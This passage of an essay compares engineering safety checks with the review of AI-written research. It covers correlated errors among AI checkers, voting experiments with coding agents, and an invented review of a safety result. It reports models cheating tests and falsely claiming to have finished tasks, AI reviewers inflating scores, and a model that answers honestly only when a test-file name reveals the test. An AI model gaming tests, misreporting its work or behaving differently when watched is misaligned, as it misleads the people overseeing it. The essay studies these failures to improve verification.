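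OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the results. It consulted an advisory group of mathematicians, which did not vouch for the proofs. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The group had also urged companies to disclose their prompts, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, but OpenAI did not publish those for the October results. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the process to see how often it fails.

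Software companies had this problem earlier. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied developers at a firm that aimed to double their output with AI. Ten months later, each developer was producing nearly twice as many code changes, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many. Automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

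A reviewer may approve a change without comment because the code is good or an automated reviewer has already caught the problems, so such an approval doesn't prove carelessness. But a reviewer with twice as many changes and no extra time can spend only half as long on each. The study covers software at a single company. The same increase in volume could do more harm in research, because researchers often can't test a conclusion the way programmers can test much of their code.

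Human review has also become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If a change takes eight hours to write and two to review, and AI cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls from ten hours to three. Review then takes two-thirds of the time instead of a fifth, so a manager who wants to go even faster will try to shorten it.

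## Do the lessons from structures apply to AI-generated research?

Most of the checks that engineers apply to structures would also be useful for AI-generated research, because they guard against similar mistakes. Research already has versions of nearly all of them, but they are usually weaker or rarer. A second AI checker may add much less protection than people expect, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes.

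Several authors have compared AI with other kinds of engineering. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an online post about artificial general intelligence, responds to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who wrote in 2021 that the field would "get there" by adopting the safety practices of other engineering professions. The post includes a joke that almost nobody in the field has called for writing a specification, the usual first step in engineering. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare AI companies with the organisations behind the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters. They argue that an organisation can complete every safety procedure and still cause a catastrophe. Sleipner is a structural example, since it failed despite expensive and very formal quality assurance.

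Twist, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science*, divide AI-run research into six linked steps: intent, experimental design, implementation, execution, evidence and claim. They use six documented failures to show where this process can go wrong. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) draws a lesson from Sleipner but applies it to software, recommending mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Neither work goes through the checks on structures one by one, so the comparison below and the invented review at the end are inferences, not published findings.

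### Six practices and their equivalents

A hand estimate works best if the engineer makes it before seeing the computer's answer. IStructE's *Can you trust your AI assistant?* describes its writer trusting AI output implicitly and then struggling to think beyond it. The nearest equivalent in research is preregistration, in which researchers record their hypothesis and method before they collect data. It is standard for clinical trials and common in parts of psychology, but unusual in AI research. It also applies only to the people who do the study. Reviewers could write down the result they expect before opening a paper, with almost no effort, but they are not required to.

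Replication is the equivalent of checking a design with a different program and method. It exists in every experimental field, but researchers get little credit for it and often only rerun the original code, which is like running the designer's own model twice. A checker can do better if the AI shows which published method it used. Bekele (2026), in *Can we trust AI with critical engineering calculations?*, asks whether an engineer can trace an AI's calculation to a published standard and verify the equations. If so, the engineer can redo the calculation without the AI.

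Clinical trials also use measurements to decide when to stop work. An independent committee reviews the results as they arrive and can recommend ending the trial if patients are being harmed. AI research has no common rule that sets beforehand which readings should stop the work, and this makes warnings easier to disregard. The cheating monitor that Chen and colleagues used comes fairly close to such a rule, but the agents in the NeurIPS test only added caveats when their AI reviewer objected. ASCE (2020) finds a similar series of disregarded warnings in many structural failures, including the Quebec Bridge and the Hyatt Regency walkway in Kansas City.

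In medicine, the amount of checking depends on the consequences. A company has to run large trials and satisfy a regulator before it can sell a new drug. But most journals send a paper to two or three reviewers whether or not anyone's safety depends on it. An AI company that uses a finding internally generally decides for itself how much to check it, whereas a British highway authority can move a bridge into a higher checking category than the designer proposed.

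Journals generally refuse to list an AI system as an author, so a named person has to answer for a published paper. That duty is much weaker than an engineer's. According to HPAC Engineering's *The Computer in Engineering*, courts hold engineers liable for computer-related accidents because engineers count as professionals. Researchers have no licence to lose, and one person cannot give hundreds of AI-written manuscripts the attention that an engineer of record owes to a bridge.

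Responsibility also requires judgement. *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, an article in STRUCTURE magazine, warns that AI tools may change the conditions in which younger engineers acquire it. Similarly, a researcher who has never run an experiment without AI could sign off on one but might not notice its flaws.

Peer reviewers have one protection that the reviewer on the FIU project lacked, because the author neither chooses nor pays them. But most are volunteers who decide for themselves how much to check. Some journals offer registered reports, which they accept based on the study plan, before anyone knows the results. That removes the pressure to find something favourable. An outside evaluator working for an AI company usually has less protection, because the company controls the evaluator's money, time and access to the model, much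 as FIGG controlled Louis Berger's fee and scope.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks down

In the famous failures, people mostly made mistakes in choosing what to model and which results to believe, and the AI agents in the NeurIPS test made much the same mistakes. These mistakes aren't specific to structural engineering, which is the main reason to think the remedies could also work for AI-generated research.

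Engineers can check a result against the laws of mechanics, which is why a few lines of arithmetic were enough to find the shear in the Sleipner wall. Most researchers have no equivalent laws to rely on. For example, they can't calculate from a law how often a language model will deceive its users. A reviewer can compare a new result with earlier experiments, but the more original the result, the fewer of those there are. Mathematics is an exception, since a reader can often test a general theorem on a simple case with a known answer.

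Structures also have safety margins that absorb modest errors, whereas one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Experiments fall somewhere in between, and researchers can create a rough margin by relying only on effects much larger than the likely error.

A harder problem is that developers train AI systems partly on what people approve of, whereas nobody had adjusted FIGG's programs to produce figures that engineers like. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that this training removes the errors people notice, so the remaining errors concentrate where human reviewers are weakest. It also cites warning signs from the companies' own reports. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A finite element program would not do either, but these figures are weak evidence about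 ordinary work because impossible tasks invite this behaviour.

Wrong research may also give no physical sign of its error. The Hartford roof sagged and the FIU bridge cracked, but a paper with a false conclusion looks the same five years later. This difference is smaller than it seems, because the gusset plates at I-35W held for 40 years and the Sleipner wall gave no recorded warning before it failed.

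The usual reply is that researchers have time to find their mistakes, because a wrong paper rarely kills anyone and others can repeat the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed light needed to travel through. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon it. The belief had lasted for decades without causing a disaster. This reply is a good one for most research, and a reason not to demand a category 3 check for every paper.

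It is much weaker when a company uses a safety finding to justify releasing an AI system. The release may then be the first real test of the finding, just as lowering the platform in the fjord was the first real test of the tricell walls. If the system is dangerous, people may learn of the mistake from the harm the system does. Error correction is also slower in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, which probably include research on whether AI systems will behave as intended.

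### What a second checker is worth

A second checker helps only by catching errors that the first one missed. Suppose each checker misses an error with probability *p*. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *p*². If they always miss the same errors, both miss it with probability *p*, and the second checker is useless. The correlation ρ measures how far the pair has moved from the first case towards the second:

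ρ = (chance that both miss − *p*²) ÷ (*p* − *p*²).

Rearranging this gives

chance that both miss = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If each checker misses 30% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.3², or 9%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss

0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195, or 19.5%.

Out of 100 errors, the first checker misses 30. An independent second checker catches 21 of those, but the correlated one catches only 10.5. Under the formula, a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of errors the second checker catches, whatever the miss rate.

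The damage is greater when the checkers are good, because independent checkers would then let almost nothing through.

| Each checker misses | Both miss, independent | Both miss, correlation 0.2 | Both miss, correlation 0.5 | Both miss, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 13.2% | 19.5% | 25.8% |
| 10% | 1% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.21% | 0.51% | 0.80% |

More checkers may not solve the problem. A correlation of 0.5 can arise when, for half the errors, the checkers either all catch the error or all miss it. They miss 30% of that half no matter how many checkers there are, so even ten would miss about 15 of every 100 errors.

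### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known experiment on this question tested separately written programs. Engineers had hoped to make software safer by giving the same specification to several teams, running all the programs together and taking a majority vote of their outputs. The calculations behind this idea assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

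Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence problem and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and was then run on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

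Two of the programs, one from each university, show how strong the effect could be. One failed 2,297 tests and the other 936, so if their failures had been independent, they would have had about two failed tests in common. They had 325. The correlation between their failures is only about 0.2, but as in the bottom row of the table, even a correlation that small matters greatly when failures are rare.

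Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. The programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, and one method is to measure the angle at one of the points. The points are on a line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Experience didn't prevent shared mistakes, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

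Knight and Leveson were careful not to claim that voting was useless, because they had tested one fairly small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately.

When programs have to be extremely reliable, testing may not be able to settle whether they fail independently. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming they do, because joint failures would be so rare that the tests would take far too long.

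### Do AI models share their errors?

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They gave the original specification to 23 models working through five agent tools, and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a further million tests, two or more programs failed together on 429, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

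Most of the failures came from one geometry error. The programs had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger than necessary. If two points are 10 units apart and the third is 1 unit above the midpoint between them, the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 covers them. The error appeared in programs written by different companies' models and in all three languages.

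Voting still helped: a single program failed 387 tests on average, and a group of three failed 131. But more than half of the single-program average comes from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 tests. Majority voting is good at overruling one bad program but can't correct a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups still failed 419 tests.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. That figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

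*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found shared errors, in a study of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Unlike ρ, this rate covers only the questions that both models got wrong. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when different companies had made them. When one model grades another, it will mark a wrong answer they share as correct.

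On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not be used to tell which one. The study attributes this to shared errors. Voting also counts weak and strong models equally, so shared errors may not be the whole explanation.

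*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Missing an error in a paper isn't the same as misjudging a forecast, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But if these figures did apply to reviewers who each miss 30% of errors, two AI reviewers would both miss about 25% of errors, while two people with a correlation of 0.2 would both miss about 13%.

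Direct evidence on AI reviewers is also discouraging. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers preferred papers written by AI, whichever model did the reviewing. When people judged 15 of the pairs of AI and human papers with the largest differences in score, they more often preferred the human paper. An AI reviewer is a poor independent check if it has the same preferences as the AI that wrote the paper and misses the same errors.

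The obvious precaution is to use different kinds of checks, such as a human reviewer as well as a model, or a new experiment as well as a second reading. It is uncertain how often human and AI reviewers miss the same errors. They may do so less often than two models would, but training an AI system on human approval could also make its remaining errors more likely to be ones that people overlook.

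### A review of an invented result

Suppose an AI company wants to release a new model. One of its AI agents has written a paper reporting that a training method cut deceptive answers from 20% of 500 test conversations to 2%. The company plans to use the paper as evidence that the model is safe. This example and its figures are invented.

Because the release depends on the result, the company hires an outside reviewer. If it only wanted to choose its next experiment, a colleague could look over the paper in an afternoon. The two sides agree on a fee and allow six weeks for the review. The reviewer gets access to both versions of the model and the training data, decides what to test, and may publish the findings, good or bad. A researcher at the company signs for the paper and must be able to explain the method without asking the agent.

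They also agree that if the reviewer's own tests find deceptive answers in more than 5% of conversations, they will delay the release until someone has explained why.

The reviewer first reads only the description of the method. Similar methods have removed about half of a model's deceptive answers, so the reviewer writes down an expected deception rate of 10%. The paper's figure is 2%. With 500 conversations, chance would move that figure by little more than one percentage point either way, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The method may be that good, but the gap gives the reviewer a reason to examine the result more closely.

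Rerunning the agent's code gives 2% again, which shows only that the agent reported its results honestly. An AI reviewer based on the same model as the agent reads the paper and recommends accepting it. The human reviewer then writes 500 new conversations and tests both versions of the model on them. The old version deceives in 22% of them and the new one in 15%.

The reviewer eventually finds the cause in the name the agent gave its test file, "deception_test", which the model could see during the test. The training examples carried the same name, so the model had learned to answer honestly when it appeared. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a similar mistake, in which an agent reveals a test by naming a file "scheming_test.py". It points out that a human researcher would be unlikely to do this, which is also why a human reviewer might not think to look for it.

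The method therefore removed about a third of the deceptive answers instead of nine-tenths. Since 15% is above the limit, the company delays the release. Without the limit, it could have added a sentence about file names to the paper and gone ahead with the release, much as the Hartford engineers attributed the extra sag to simplifying assumptions.

The company might cite nine other AI-written papers that also found the model safe, but their agreement is weaker evidence if all ten papers rest on the same assumption about how models behave. Suppose each paper has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. But if the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and its being false would make all ten papers wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. The reviewer would learn more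 by testing that assumption than by reading the other nine papers.

A result of 2% on the reviewer's own tests would still have left some doubt, because the test conversations last a few minutes, while the released model may work for days with access to people's files and money. Engineers could build full-scale sections of the Sleipner walls and load them until they broke. But the company can't safely test whether the model would do serious harm if given the chance, so the reviewer has to judge how much short conversations reveal about longer and riskier work.
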